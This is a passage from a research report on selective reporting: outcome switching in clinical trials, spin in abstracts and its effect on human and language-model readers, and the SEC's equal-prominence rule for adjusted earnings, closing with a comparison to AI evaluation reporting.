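|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues (2009) | Heart, joint and digestive disease | 46 of 147 (31%) |
| Chen and colleagues | All of medicine | 130 of 389 (33%) |
| Kapp and colleagues | COVID-19 drugs | 104 (49% of those compared) |
| Pellat and colleagues | Colorectal cancer | 23 of 101 (23%) |
| Shang and colleagues | Digestive and liver disease | 76 of 285 (27%) |

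A review by Jones and colleagues of 27 comparisons made up to 2014 found a median share of 31%. Individual results ranged from 0% (none of 66 trials) to 100% (in a comparison that could assess only one trial). A 2023 meta-analysis of 89 articles, summarised by Prieto and colleagues, put the share at about a third, with a 95% interval of 29% to 37%, and found that changes to secondary outcomes were more common. The samples differ too much to establish a trend, but nothing in them suggests that the problem has become less common since 2009.

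Late registration hides some discrepancies between registers and papers. Researchers who register after finishing a trial can copy the outcome from their draft paper, so the two will match. When Jones and colleagues restricted their review to comparisons that used outcomes registered in advance, the median discrepancy rate rose from 31% to 41%. About half of the colorectal cancer trials had registered after they started, which may partly explain why their rate looks low.

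Vague entries cause a similar problem, because almost any result would match them. Most comparisons leave such trials out. Chen and colleagues excluded 170 of 559 trials (30%), leaving 389. Of those excluded, 74 had entries with no clear primary outcome, 92 were registered only after completion and 4 were not registered. The rate of 33% therefore describes trials with reasonably good records, and nobody knows the rate among the rest.

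Most papers don't mention these changes. Among trials whose primary outcome changed, 16 of the 104 on COVID-19 and none of the 23 on colorectal cancer disclosed the change in the paper. Peer review seems to catch few of these problems. Kapp and colleagues followed 78 COVID-19 trials from preprint to journal and found that reporting had barely improved on most of the points they checked.

It's harder to establish whether the changes make the results look better, because papers often give no figures for the outcome they dropped. Mathieu and colleagues could judge the effect in 23 of their 46 trials, and in 19 of those the change favoured a statistically significant result. This is usually quoted as 83%, but the true share could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the other 23 changes favoured significance, to 91%, if all of them did. Later studies found lower shares. Pellat and colleagues could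 judge 16 changes, of which 6 favoured significance. Shang and colleagues linked 32 of 56 to significant results, but their method partly assumed what it was meant to test, because it allowed an omitted outcome to count as non-significant even when nobody outside the trial knew how it had turned out.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the distortion directly by comparing trials that had changed their primary outcome with trials that hadn't. They converted the results of 338 trials to odds ratios, arranged so that a value below 1 meant the treatment did better. Reported effects were 16% larger on average in the changed trials, with a 95% interval of 4% to 27%. At that average, an odds ratio of 0.80 in an unchanged trial would be about 0.67 in a changed one.

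That estimate depends heavily on trials with more than two treatment groups. When Chen and colleagues left them out, the difference shrank to 4% and was no longer significant. Switching may distort results most in these trials because they offer more comparisons to choose from. The trials may also be unusual in some other way, which could affect the estimate because they made up 31% of the changed trials but only 18% of the unchanged ones. The study can't separate the two explanations.

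None of the nine comparisons that looked at funding found that industry-funded trials changed their outcomes significantly more often than other trials. Eight found no significant relationship, and the ninth found that industry-funded trials kept to their registered outcomes more often. Study 329 is therefore a poor guide to who changes outcomes. Academics with no product to sell can also have a reason to change them, because they need to publish papers.

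The measured rate of selective reporting depends heavily on what researchers count, as two recent results summarised by Prieto and colleagues show. A 2024 study of 82 stroke trials found selective reporting in 72 (88%). A study of 600 trials from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments, found an available plan for only 123 and judged 6 of those (5%) to be at high risk of bias from selective reporting. The stroke study checked about ten outcomes per trial and counted ambiguous reporting as a fault, so each trial had many chances to fail. The Cochrane study considered only primary outcomes and asked whether a change was likely to have biased the result. It could therefore allow for changes made for good reason, which simply matching plans against papers can't do. The two figures could both be accurate for the same body of research. The lack of an available plan for the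 other 477 Cochrane trials is probably a more serious finding than the 5%.

When researchers post results on a register, readers can check a paper's numbers as well as whether its outcomes were switched. Hartung and colleagues (2014) compared 110 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov with the matching papers. The numerical result for the primary outcome differed in 20% of them. The counts of serious side effects differed in 38 trials, and in 33 of these the register's count was higher than the paper's.

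### Letters to five journals

All of these comparisons came out long after doctors had read the papers. Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford wanted to correct the record soon after a trial was published. Starting in October 2015, their COMPare project checked every trial published over six weeks in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. When a paper left out planned outcomes or added new ones without disclosing it, the team wrote to the journal. All five journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, which require such disclosure.

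In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials and sent letters about 58 of them. On average, the tr papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of more than five undisclosed new outcomes per trial. Shang and colleagues cite this last figure as evidence that the problem reaches the top journals.

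*The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals* published 23 of the 58 letters, typically after about three months, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The editors of *Annals* printed the letters but disputed the method. They argued that register entries are often incomplete or out of date, that their own staff already compared papers with full protocols, and that readers shouldn't treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate measure of a trial's quality.

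The editors were right that register entries are often too thin to show what researchers planned. COMPare used the protocol wherever a version from before the trial began was public, but it found one for only 29 of the 67 trials. For the other 38, outsiders had nothing better than the register. A private check by the journal's staff may be more thorough, but readers can't see it, and it doesn't supply the explanation that should appear in the paper under the CONSORT guidelines. COMPare's count also gives a minor secondary measure the same weight as an outcome that could change a doctor's decision, so the number of letters overstates how many of the papers reached a doubtful conclusion.

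### Did the rules change what trials find?

If researchers used to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, requiring them to name it beforehand should lead to fewer successful trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, tested this on 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded between 1970 and 2012 by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body.

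| Published | Trials | Significant benefit on the primary outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 30 | 17 (57%) |
| After 2000 | 25 | 2 (8%) |

The drop is far too large to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether it happened because later trials more often compared a drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo, or because company sponsorship had changed. Neither explained the drop.

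Other explanations for the drop remain open. The later trials registered their outcomes and the earlier ones didn't, but other things also changed around 2000. Heart patients were getting better routine care by then, which left less room for a new drug to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Comparing the two periods can't separate these causes from the effect of registration. A more direct check would be to compare the 30 early trials with their original protocols, as Le Noury and colleagues did for Study 329, and count how many of the 17 successes were on the outcome the researchers had first named.

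Registered reports in psychology allow a comparison within a single period. Researchers who use this format send a journal their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting any data. Reviewers can then ask for changes while the design can still be improved. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. The researchers then run the study and submit the full paper, and the reviewers check that it follows the plan and labels any extra analyses as unplanned. Reviewers therefore read the plan twice, whereas a plan in an ordinary register may never be read. A flattering result also doesn't improve the researchers' chance of publication, because the journal has already accepted the paper.

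Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They looked at the first hypothesis each paper tested, which the results supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers chose which format to use, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who doubts a hypothesis has more reason to want a guarantee of publication. Many of the registered reports were also replications, which repeat an earlier study, often because researchers suspect it was wrong. This explains only part of the gap, because the success rate was still only about half among the registered reports that tested something new.

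The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been correct and every test had 80% power, only about 80% of the tests should have succeeded. Psychologists' hypotheses aren't always correct, and many of their studies have less power than that, so a good number of failures must have gone unreported. Some were probably whole studies that nobody published, and others may have been outcomes or analyses that researchers left out of published papers. Scheel and colleagues' comparison can't show how many were of each kind.

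## Abstracts compared with full papers, and experiments on readers

A paper can report every planned outcome and still mislead the many people who read only its abstract. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite a finding by Islamaj Dogan and colleagues (2009) that clinicians are 2.4 times more likely to read an abstract than a full article. The abstract's figures may disagree with those in the paper, or the figures may be right while the wording or emphasis gives a false impression.

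### Abstracts with wrong figures

Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999), in *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, checked 44 abstracts from each of six medical journals, including *JAMA* and *The Lancet*. They called an abstract deficient if it contained data that conflicted with the paper or didn't appear in it. The share of deficient abstracts ranged from 18% to 68% across the journals. The measure counts trivial and serious errors alike, so it can't show how often a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

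PEDro's *A reminder to guide practice using information from the full-text (not abstract)* describes a study that found abstracts of physiotherapy trials for low back pain were often incomplete and inconsistent with the full text. The study advised physiotherapists not to rely on abstracts when using trials to guide treatment.

Software can now make such comparisons on a much larger scale, but the results are hard to interpret. In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) scored 10,000 biomedical abstracts by how well each article's text supported its abstract. On one of the four measures, which runs from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.63 and the lowest tenth fell below 0.47. These scores aren't error rates, partly because the researchers removed tables from the articles before scoring, so a correct number that appeared only in a table could count as unsupported. An abstract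 made up entirely of true sentences could also score well even if it left out the main result. The four measures often disagreed about which abstracts were good, and one had almost no correlation with the other three.

### Right figures, misleading emphasis

Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 72 randomised trials that had found no significant difference on their primary outcomes. Their paper is the most cited investigation of spin in medicine, according to metaresearch.nl's *A Brief Overview of Spin*. They found spin in the conclusions of 42 of the abstracts (58%), and identified three main strategies:

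- stressing significant results from elsewhere in the trial, such as a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients
- treating a non-significant difference as proof that two treatments work equally well
- claiming a benefit without acknowledging that the primary outcome showed none

One version of the first strategy is to report how much the treated patients improved since the start of the trial. Patients often improve regardless of which treatment they get, so this improvement is not evidence that the new treatment worked better than the old one. In *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, this was the most common form of spin in the results sections, with 11 cases among 51 abstracts.

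Researchers also classify spin by its extent (how many sections of the paper contain it) and its level. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* rates the level as high when the conclusion expresses no uncertainty and doesn't recommend further trials, and low when it expresses uncertainty and recommends further trials.

Later counts vary by field. Among abstracts of trials with non-significant primary outcomes, 57% contained spin in cardiovascular medicine (53 of 93, in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*), 63% in wound care (17 of 27, in *“Spin” in wound care research*) and 78% in children's dentistry (40 of 51). In the more serious wound care cases, eight abstracts claimed that the treatment worked. Another six acknowledged the non-significant result but emphasised other, significant ones. Reading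 the whole paper may not help much, since 67% of the main texts in the cardiovascular sample also contained spin. Readers would have to check the authors' interpretation against the results for the primary outcome.

Yun and colleagues reproduce the abstract of a breast cancer trial by Osborne and colleagues (2002) beside a version that researchers later rewrote to remove the spin. Both versions hide the drugs' names. The trial's primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed.

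| Part of the abstract | Published version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Result on the primary outcome | Treatment A was "as effective as" B | Treatment A was "not more effective than" B |
| Figures for that result | Hazard ratio 0.92, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43 | The same |
| Deaths | Not given | 35.4% on A, 33.5% on B |
| Conclusion | A was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it | A was "not more effective" |

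A hazard ratio compares how quickly patients in two groups reach an event, here the growth or spread of their cancer. A value below 1 favours treatment A. The interval runs from a 26% lower rate of progression with A to a 14% higher one, so the trial didn't show which treatment was better. The researchers nevertheless claimed in the published abstract that the two were equally effective. To support that claim, they would have needed to set in advance how much worse A could be and still count as equally good, then show that the whole interval stayed within that limit.

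The sentence in the conclusion changes the reader's impression the most. It strengthens the claim of equal effectiveness to "at least" equal and adds that the results lean towards A. Someone who read only that sentence would think A was probably the better drug. The rewritten conclusion is more cautious but still too definite, since the trial did not establish which drug delays progression longer.

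### Three experiments on human readers

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested whether spin changes how clinicians judge a treatment. They took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials that had non-significant primary outcomes and contained spin, and rewrote each one without the spin, staying within 25 words of the original length. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read one abstract each, half to a version with spin and half to a version without. The clinicians, who didn't know what the study was about, rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

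Readers given an abstract with spin gave ratings 0.71 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 1.35. The effect size was 0.24, which means the difference was about a quarter of the usual spread in the ratings. In a random pair with one reader from each group, the reader of the spun abstract would give the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. Readers of spun abstracts also judged the trials to be less rigorous, so they may have noticed that something was wrong.

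The abstract of this trial contains a numerical error. It reports a difference in rigour ratings of −0.59, with a 95% interval of −1.13 to 0.05 and a p-value of 0.034, but an interval that includes zero should have a p-value above 0.05. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, since −0.59 is exactly midway between −1.13 and −0.05. Chiu and colleagues repeated the faulty interval in their review three years later.

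A larger trial in Japan found that overstated conclusions had no effect on its main measure, doctors' ratings of the treatment's benefit. Shinohara and colleagues (2017) analysed ratings from 567 primary care doctors, each of whom read one of five psychiatry abstracts. Half saw a version with an overstated conclusion, and half saw one with a plain conclusion. The two versions were otherwise identical, and the researchers added the primary outcome results where the original abstract had left them out. The average benefit rating was 4.10 with the overstated conclusion and 4.18 without it. The doctors did notice the overstatement, since they rated those conclusions almost a full point less valid.

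Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, found a very large effect. They wrote four abstracts for an invented trial of two back pain drugs, "Naranex" and "Bulofil". All four gave Naranex the same advantage of 1.31 points on a 24-point disability scale. The p-value was 0.06 in two abstracts and 0.04 in the other two, and one abstract in each pair contained spin. Readers rated their agreement that Naranex was better from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

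| Version of the abstract | Median agreement |
|---|---|
| p = 0.06, no spin | 1 |
| p = 0.06, with spin | 6 |
| p = 0.04, no spin | 7 |
| p = 0.04, with spin | 7 |

Spin therefore made a non-significant result look almost as convincing as a significant one. It had no visible effect on the significant result, but readers of the plain version had already given that result the highest possible score. The table also shows that readers relied heavily on the 5% threshold. Without spin, moving the p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 raised the median score from 1 to 7, although the estimated benefit was the same.

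The three trials may have reached different results because they changed different parts of the abstracts. Shinohara's team altered only the conclusion and gave both groups the primary outcome result. More than 60% of the doctors in that trial said they had relied mainly on the results section. Jankowski and colleagues put spin in the title, results and conclusion. Their plain abstract stated that there was no significant difference, while the spun one left readers to work this out from the numbers. Boutron and colleagues also changed more than the conclusion, often by adding or removing secondary outcomes.

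The amount of spin also differed. One of the five overstated conclusions in the Japanese trial first reported that the treatment didn't relieve hot flushes, its main target, and then mentioned small gains in sleep and mood. This spin is mild compared with that in the Naranex abstract, whose title said the drug "improved patient's condition".

The type of reader may also matter, though it isn't clear how. Experienced cancer researchers resisted spin less well than family doctors, the opposite of what one might expect. Only 11% of the doctors whom Shinohara's team invited visited the study's website, and those who did were probably keener readers of research than their colleagues. Jankowski and colleagues recruited mostly students, and about a quarter of their volunteers didn't finish.

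Chance could account for some of the gap. The effect in the 2014 trial could have been as small as 0.07 points, and the Japanese results are compatible with an effect of up to 0.28. But the difference between the two estimates is larger than chance alone would usually produce (p ≈ 0.04), so differences in design or readers probably contributed. None of the trials varied these features one at a time. Spin may affect readers mainly when it obscures the primary result, which would best fit all three trials, but nobody has tested this directly.

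All three experiments measured opinions about an anonymous treatment, whereas doctors choosing a drug would normally have other information. Chiu and colleagues found only one study, by Roest and colleagues, that related to real decisions. It identified three trials of antidepressants for anxiety whose published reports contained spin and whose results the US drug regulator had judged questionable or negative. The regulator does its own review of each trial, so this shows that experts with fuller information can reach a different conclusion from the paper, but not how spin affects doctors who have only the abstract.

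### Language models as readers

Doctors and patients increasingly use language models to summarise medical research, so Yun and colleagues tested whether spin affects the models' output. They gave 22 models the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from the 2014 trial and the same questions that the clinicians had answered. On average, the models rated a treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians. All 22 models had a larger gap than the clinicians.

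Many of the models could nevertheless identify spin when asked to look for it. Their average accuracy was 67%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 97%. (One sentence in the paper gives 76%, but its other figures are consistent with 67%.) Even models that were more than 80% accurate at detecting spin had larger rating gaps than the clinicians.

A model can show a large gap without being misled by the spin, because the gap also grows when the model rates the plain abstract very low. In one example, GPT-4o Mini gave the spun abstract 7 out of 10 and the plain one 3. The plain abstract's conclusion states outright that treatment A was not more effective, and taking that literally is reasonable, so the comparison with clinicians may exaggerate how badly the models did.

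Yun and colleagues also had every model rewrite the abstracts in language simple enough for a ten-year-old, then asked three of the models to rate the treatments from these summaries alone. The three models rated treatments 2.5, 3.6 and 4.3 points higher when the summaries came from spun abstracts, so the spin survived the rewriting in some form. It is uncertain how much it would mislead a patient, because no people rated the summaries and the three models were themselves sensitive to spin.

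Changes to the prompt reduced the problem. The table shows the average gap in rated benefit for the cancer abstracts and for a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields. GPT-4o wrote the plain versions of the abstracts in the second set.

| Instructions to the model | Cancer abstracts | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it, given the correct answer on whether there is spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
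| Rate it, given the model's own earlier answer on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Look for spin, then rate it in the same reply | 1.14 | Smaller reduction |

The models' own labels didn't help on the second set, probably because the labels were less reliable there. Average detection accuracy fell to 60%. Yun and colleagues had no human ratings for these abstracts, so their finding that models are more susceptible than people is based only on the 30 cancer trials. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could behave differently.

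### Software that checks for switched outcomes

To detect spin automatically, a program has to find the primary outcome, find the outcomes reported in the results and decide whether they match it, before it can judge whether the conclusion overstates the results. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested only the matching step, which is needed to catch outcome switching. They gave small, freely available language models pairs of outcomes and asked whether the reported one corresponded to the primary one.

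The best system, a majority vote among three models, was right on 90% of 2,496 test pairs. A program that always answered "different" would have been right on 79%, because that share of the pairs didn't match. The system missed about 110 of the roughly 530 true matches, and each miss could lead to a false accusation of outcome switching. It also accepted about 135 pairs that didn't match, which could leave a real switch undetected.

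Its F1 score, which combines the share of its claimed matches that were correct with the share of true matches it found, was 0.78. BERT, an older type of language model, had scored between 0.87 and 0.90 after training on this specific task, but its test was easier because it included duplicate pairs. Ajdovec and colleagues tested only models that could run on a single graphics card, so larger ones might do better. They also asked the models to explain their answers. More than half of the explanations were useful, but about one in ten contained invented material.

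The correct answers in the test are debatable. The annotator counted "glycaemic control" as a match for HbA1c, a specific measure of blood sugar, but a paper that reports only "glycaemic control" leaves readers unsure which measure its authors used. Even perfect matching would not have flagged the breast cancer abstract, because it named and reported its primary outcome, and the problem was in the interpretation.

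### What a structured abstract must contain

A structured abstract has fixed headings, such as Background, Methods, Results and Conclusions. For randomised trials, a 2008 extension of the CONSORT checklist, CONSORT for Abstracts, also sets out what authors should put under them. They should describe the participants and treatments, identify the primary outcome, and report how many people they assigned to each group, how many they analysed, and any important side effects. For the primary outcome, they should give the result in each group and the size of the difference, with a confidence interval or another measure of precision. They should also include the trial's registration number and funding source.

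These rules make it harder to lead with a flattering secondary outcome and leave out the primary one. They do less to prevent misleading wording, because they require only a general interpretation of the results under Conclusions. The breast cancer abstract already had headings, a named primary outcome, a hazard ratio and a confidence interval, and its conclusion was still misleading. But the Japanese trial suggests that the required information still helps, since doctors who could see the primary result weren't swayed by an overstated conclusion. The most important of these rules couldn't be applied to an AI evaluation without a primary outcome.

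Structured abstracts also tend to be more complete. Prechelt, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract*, found that only 29% of 362 abstracts covered the background, objective, method, result and conclusion. The share was twice as high among structured abstracts. One of the five publications they sampled requires this format, so its other editorial standards may explain part of the difference. They also describe an experiment by Budgen, Kitchenham and colleagues in which 64 people judged abstracts in both formats. The structured versions scored 6.6 points higher on an 18-item completeness checklist.

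Adding a limitations section to an abstract seems to do little to make readers more cautious. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, 300 clinicians rated their confidence in a review's results from 0 to 10 after reading its abstract. The average was 4.4 with a limitations section and 4.6 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

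## Company earnings releases and the rule of equal prominence

CONSORT for Abstracts lists what a trial abstract should contain, but authors still decide what to stress. US securities law also covers emphasis. A listed company may announce a profit figure it has defined itself, as long as it gives the standard figure at least equal prominence.

The standard earnings figure follows generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the common rules for American company accounts. GAAP profit includes costs that managers often consider unrepresentative, such as closing a factory. A non-GAAP figure excludes amounts that the closest GAAP figure includes, or includes amounts that it excludes. Companies now usually call their non-GAAP earnings "adjusted", but around 2001 they usually called them "pro forma".

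Both figures normally appear first in an earnings release, the press release in which a company announces its quarterly results. The CFA Institute (2007), a professional body for investment analysts, pointed out that companies publish this release some weeks before they file their formal report with the regulator. Investors therefore react to the summary before they can read the full accounts.

### A loss and a profit from the same quarter

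The table shows an invented company's quarter in millions of dollars, ignoring interest and tax.

| | GAAP | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 200 | 200 |
| Running costs | −172 | −172 |
| Staff pay in shares | −14 | left out |
| Closing a factory | −22 | left out |
| Gain on selling a building | +4 | +4 |
| Result | loss of 4 | profit of 32 |

The arithmetic is correct in both columns. The company could defend the second column by pointing out that paying staff in shares uses no cash and that it doesn't close a factory every year. A critic could answer that the staff would want more cash if they got no shares. The company also kept the gain from selling the building in that column, though the sale is no more typical of its business than the factory closure.

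The company can include or exclude each of three items, so it has eight possible versions of its profit. They range from a loss of $8 million to a profit of $32 million, and six of the eight are profits. Picking one after seeing them all is much like picking the most flattering of eight definitions of bleeding. In a real case, AT&T lost 39 cents per share under GAAP in the fourth quarter of 2001 but reported a pro forma profit of 5 cents.

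### Which figure companies stress

*Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases* (Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto, 2004) covers 1,518 releases from 253 companies, for three quarters of 2001 and the same three quarters of 2002. The sample includes only companies that had reported pro forma earnings in early 2001, so the results don't describe companies in general. The pro forma figure was in the headline of 20% of the releases and the GAAP figure in 9%. The GAAP figure appeared only in the financial statements at the end in 17% of the releases, compared with 2% for the pro forma figure.

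Companies tended to stress whichever figure made them look better. They placed a figure earlier in the release when it had risen since the same quarter of the previous year. They also placed the pro forma figure earlier when it showed a profit and the GAAP figure showed a loss, which happened in about a fifth of the quarters. These effects were modest. Releases with a pro forma profit and a GAAP loss ranked about 8 percentile points higher in emphasis on the pro forma figure.

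A company could have an innocent reason to emphasize pro forma earnings, because they may be a better guide to its business. Bowen and colleagues therefore also compared each company with itself over time, and found that it gave a figure more emphasis in quarters when that figure had improved. If managers were simply stressing the more informative measure, their choice should rarely change from one quarter to the next.

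Share prices moved more closely with pro forma results when companies stressed them. Bowen and colleagues ranked quarters by the change in pro forma earnings and by the company's share return in the three days around the announcement. Moving from the bottom to the top of the earnings ranking was associated with a rise of 30 percentile points in the return ranking when the pro forma figure was in the headline or first two paragraphs, and 17 points when it came later. For GAAP figures, the difference between placements wasn't statistically significant. Companies chose the placement themselves, so they may have stressed pro forma figures that investors already cared about.

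In an experiment, Elliott (2006), *Are Investors Influenced by Pro Forma Emphasis and Reconciliations in Earnings Announcements?*, tested the effects of emphasising a pro forma figure and of including a reconciliation, a table that shows step by step how the pro forma and GAAP figures differ. Nonprofessional investors judged the company's performance more favourably when the pro forma figure, the higher of the two, came before the GAAP figure. The presence of a pro forma figure alone didn't sway them, and a reconciliation weakened the effect of emphasis. The investors didn't seem to consider the emphasised figure more informative, so Elliott concluded that the emphasis had probably influenced them unintentionally.

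The reconciliation had the opposite effect on professional analysts, who saw pro forma earnings as more reliable and relied on them more. That may be justified, because a figure analysts can check deserves more trust than one they can't. But it also means a company can make its own figure more persuasive by showing how it calculated it.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a figure must be emphasized to influence readers. Bowen and colleagues describe an experiment by Frederickson and Miller in which reporting a pro forma figure changed the judgments of MBA students but not those of analysts.

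### What the rules require

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted its rules on non-GAAP figures in January 2003, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The SEC's *Regulation G* (2003) requires a company that publishes material information containing such a figure to also give the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation between the two. For the invented company, the reconciliation would start from the loss of $4 million, add back $14 million for pay in shares and $22 million for the factory, and arrive at $32 million. Regulation G also bans non-GAAP figures that mislead through a false statement or an omission.

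A second rule, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, covers documents that companies file with the SEC, and its main requirements also apply to earnings releases. Companies must give the GAAP figure "equal or greater prominence" and explain why they use the non-GAAP figure, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

Prominence is partly a matter of judgement, so the SEC's staff publish examples of what they object to. The table applies the examples from the SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021, last updated December 2022) to the invented company.

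| What the staff object to | How the invented company could do it |
|---|---|
| Putting the company's own figure first, or leaving out the GAAP figure | Using the headline "Adjusted profit of $32 million" |
| Praising only the company's own figure | Calling the adjusted profit "exceptional" and saying nothing about the loss |
| Giving a ratio based only on the company's own figure | Reporting an adjusted profit margin of 16% without the GAAP margin of −2% |
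| Using type to stress the company's own figure | Printing the adjusted profit in bold and the loss in plain type |
| Charting only the company's own figure | Showing a bar chart of adjusted profit alone |
| Discussing only the company's own figure | Explaining the adjusted profit at length without explaining the loss |
| Printing a full income statement of non-GAAP figures | Publishing the "Adjusted" column from the earlier table |

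The staff also object to a reconciliation that starts with the company's own figure. They apply these points even to the order in which a company discusses its results. Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* reproduces a letter in which the staff asked a company to put its GAAP results first, after it had discussed adjusted EBITDA (a version of profit before interest, tax and some other costs) ahead of its net loss.

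Equal prominence doesn't fix a figure that is misleading in itself, and the staff warn that even detailed disclosure may not. One example is a figure that leaves out normal, recurring cash costs of running the business. The staff count a cost as recurring even if it comes at irregular intervals, so a company that closes a factory every few years may struggle to justify leaving out the cost. Another example is a figure that leaves out one-off losses but keeps one-off gains, such as the invented company's adjusted profit of $32 million, which would be $28 million without the gain on the building.

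A company may also break the rules if it starts leaving out a cost that it used to include, unless it discloses and explains the change. It may have to recalculate earlier quarters too. This resembles the distinction in clinical trials between an explained change of outcome and outcome switching.

### Reporting before and after the rules

Companies had begun to change their releases before the rules existed. The table gives Bowen and colleagues' results for each year.

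| Share of releases | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro forma figure comes first | 81% | 49% |
| GAAP figure comes first | 19% | 51% |
| Pro forma figure in the headline | 24% | 15% |
| GAAP figure in the headline | 7% | 12% |

The Enron scandal broke in October 2001, and in December the SEC warned companies about pro forma figures. Most of the 2001 releases in the sample probably came out before both events. The choice of companies may explain some of the change, since all of them used pro forma figures in early 2001 and some would have dropped them by 2002 anyway. But emphasis still shifted towards GAAP figures when Bowen and colleagues looked only at releases that included both kinds.

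The share of S&P 500 companies reporting pro forma earnings fell from 77% in 2001 to 54% in 2003, and those that continued gave the figures less prominence. The effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of the scandals. According to the magazine CFO, only about a quarter of the companies that had stopped using pro forma figures gave Regulation G as the reason. The software company Intuit moved its pro forma earnings higher up in its releases after the rule took effect.

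Adjusted figures are now very common. Calcbench's *72 percent of S&P 500 companies reported adjusted earnings in 2025* (2026) counted 361 companies that had adjusted their net income or earnings per share. Adjusted profit was higher than GAAP profit at 87% of them, and the adjustments added a net $271 billion across the group. The counts from the early 2000s may have used a different definition, so the exact increase is unclear. However, Free Writings' *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2025) reports that the SEC has seen non-GAAP figures become more common and more prominent over two decades.

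The SEC did little at first to enforce equal prominence. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that SEC staff published little guidance on the requirement in 2003. The staff issued more detailed guidance in 2016. *Bringing order to non-GAAP financial measures* describes the first enforcement action over prominence, which came about 15 years after the rule. More often, the staff write to companies and ask them to change what they publish. RSM (2023), an accounting firm, listed non-GAAP figures as the second most frequent subject of SEC review comments.

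The letters haven't ended the problem. Ho (2025) reports in *SEC Officials* that Heather Rosenberger, chief accountant of the division that reviews company reports, still expected to discuss misleading figures at future conferences. Her colleague Sarah Lowe said companies should generally remove a figure from their next filing once the staff object to it.

The rules could also change. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, the SEC's chair says he ordered a comprehensive review of that regulation, which contains Item 10(e).

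### The case for adjusted earnings

Managers argue that adjusted earnings give a clearer picture of a company's core business, and many professional investors want them. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2001 survey in which 76% of portfolio managers found pro forma reporting at least somewhat useful and 67% opposed banning it from press releases. In another survey, 27% of people at a finance executives' conference said they included pro forma figures because analysts had asked for them.

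The argument is most plausible for companies whose GAAP profits are a poor guide to their value. Bowen and colleagues found that technology companies and companies with a history of losses emphasized GAAP earnings less than other companies did, as the argument implies. They emphasized revenue more, but gave pro forma earnings no more prominence.

Large one-off items may be costs more often than gains, so the high share of upward adjustments doesn't prove bias. Companies sometimes remove gains too. According to Calcbench, adjustments for investments lowered the group's 2025 profits by a net $7.9 billion. Evidence suggests that investors were too optimistic about pro forma figures before the rules. The further a company's pro forma earnings exceeded its GAAP earnings, the lower its later share returns tended to be.

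Companies sometimes tell the SEC's staff that they should be allowed to keep a measure because managers use it or investors expect it. According to Ho, Lowe said these reasons alone generally don't excuse a misleading figure, though the rules make exceptions for some measures, such as those in important loan agreements.

### How the standard figure limits the choice

A company can choose its own profit figure after seeing the results, but it must also give readers the standard (GAAP) figure and explain the difference, so the SEC doesn't have to decide which measure is best. An investor who thinks pay in shares is a real cost can subtract $14 million from the invented company's adjusted profit and get $18 million. Because everyone knows in advance that the GAAP figure must appear, it serves some of the purpose of a primary outcome.

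The rule of equal prominence depends on an agreed accounting standard that companies can't rewrite to make a bad quarter look better. It also depends on auditors, who check the annual accounts, though they can fail, as Enron's did. The Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators* explains that companies may not put non-GAAP figures in the GAAP financial statements or the notes to them, which keeps the two kinds of figure separate. Finally, the rule needs a regulator that reads what companies publish and can make them change it.

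AI evaluation has no agreed standard score, and developers can get different scores on the same benchmark by using different harnesses. There are some outside evaluators, and audit duties and regulation are beginning to emerge, but no auditor or regulator can enforce equal prominence until there is a standard score to present alongside the developer's own.

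## Counts of what AI papers and model reports disclose

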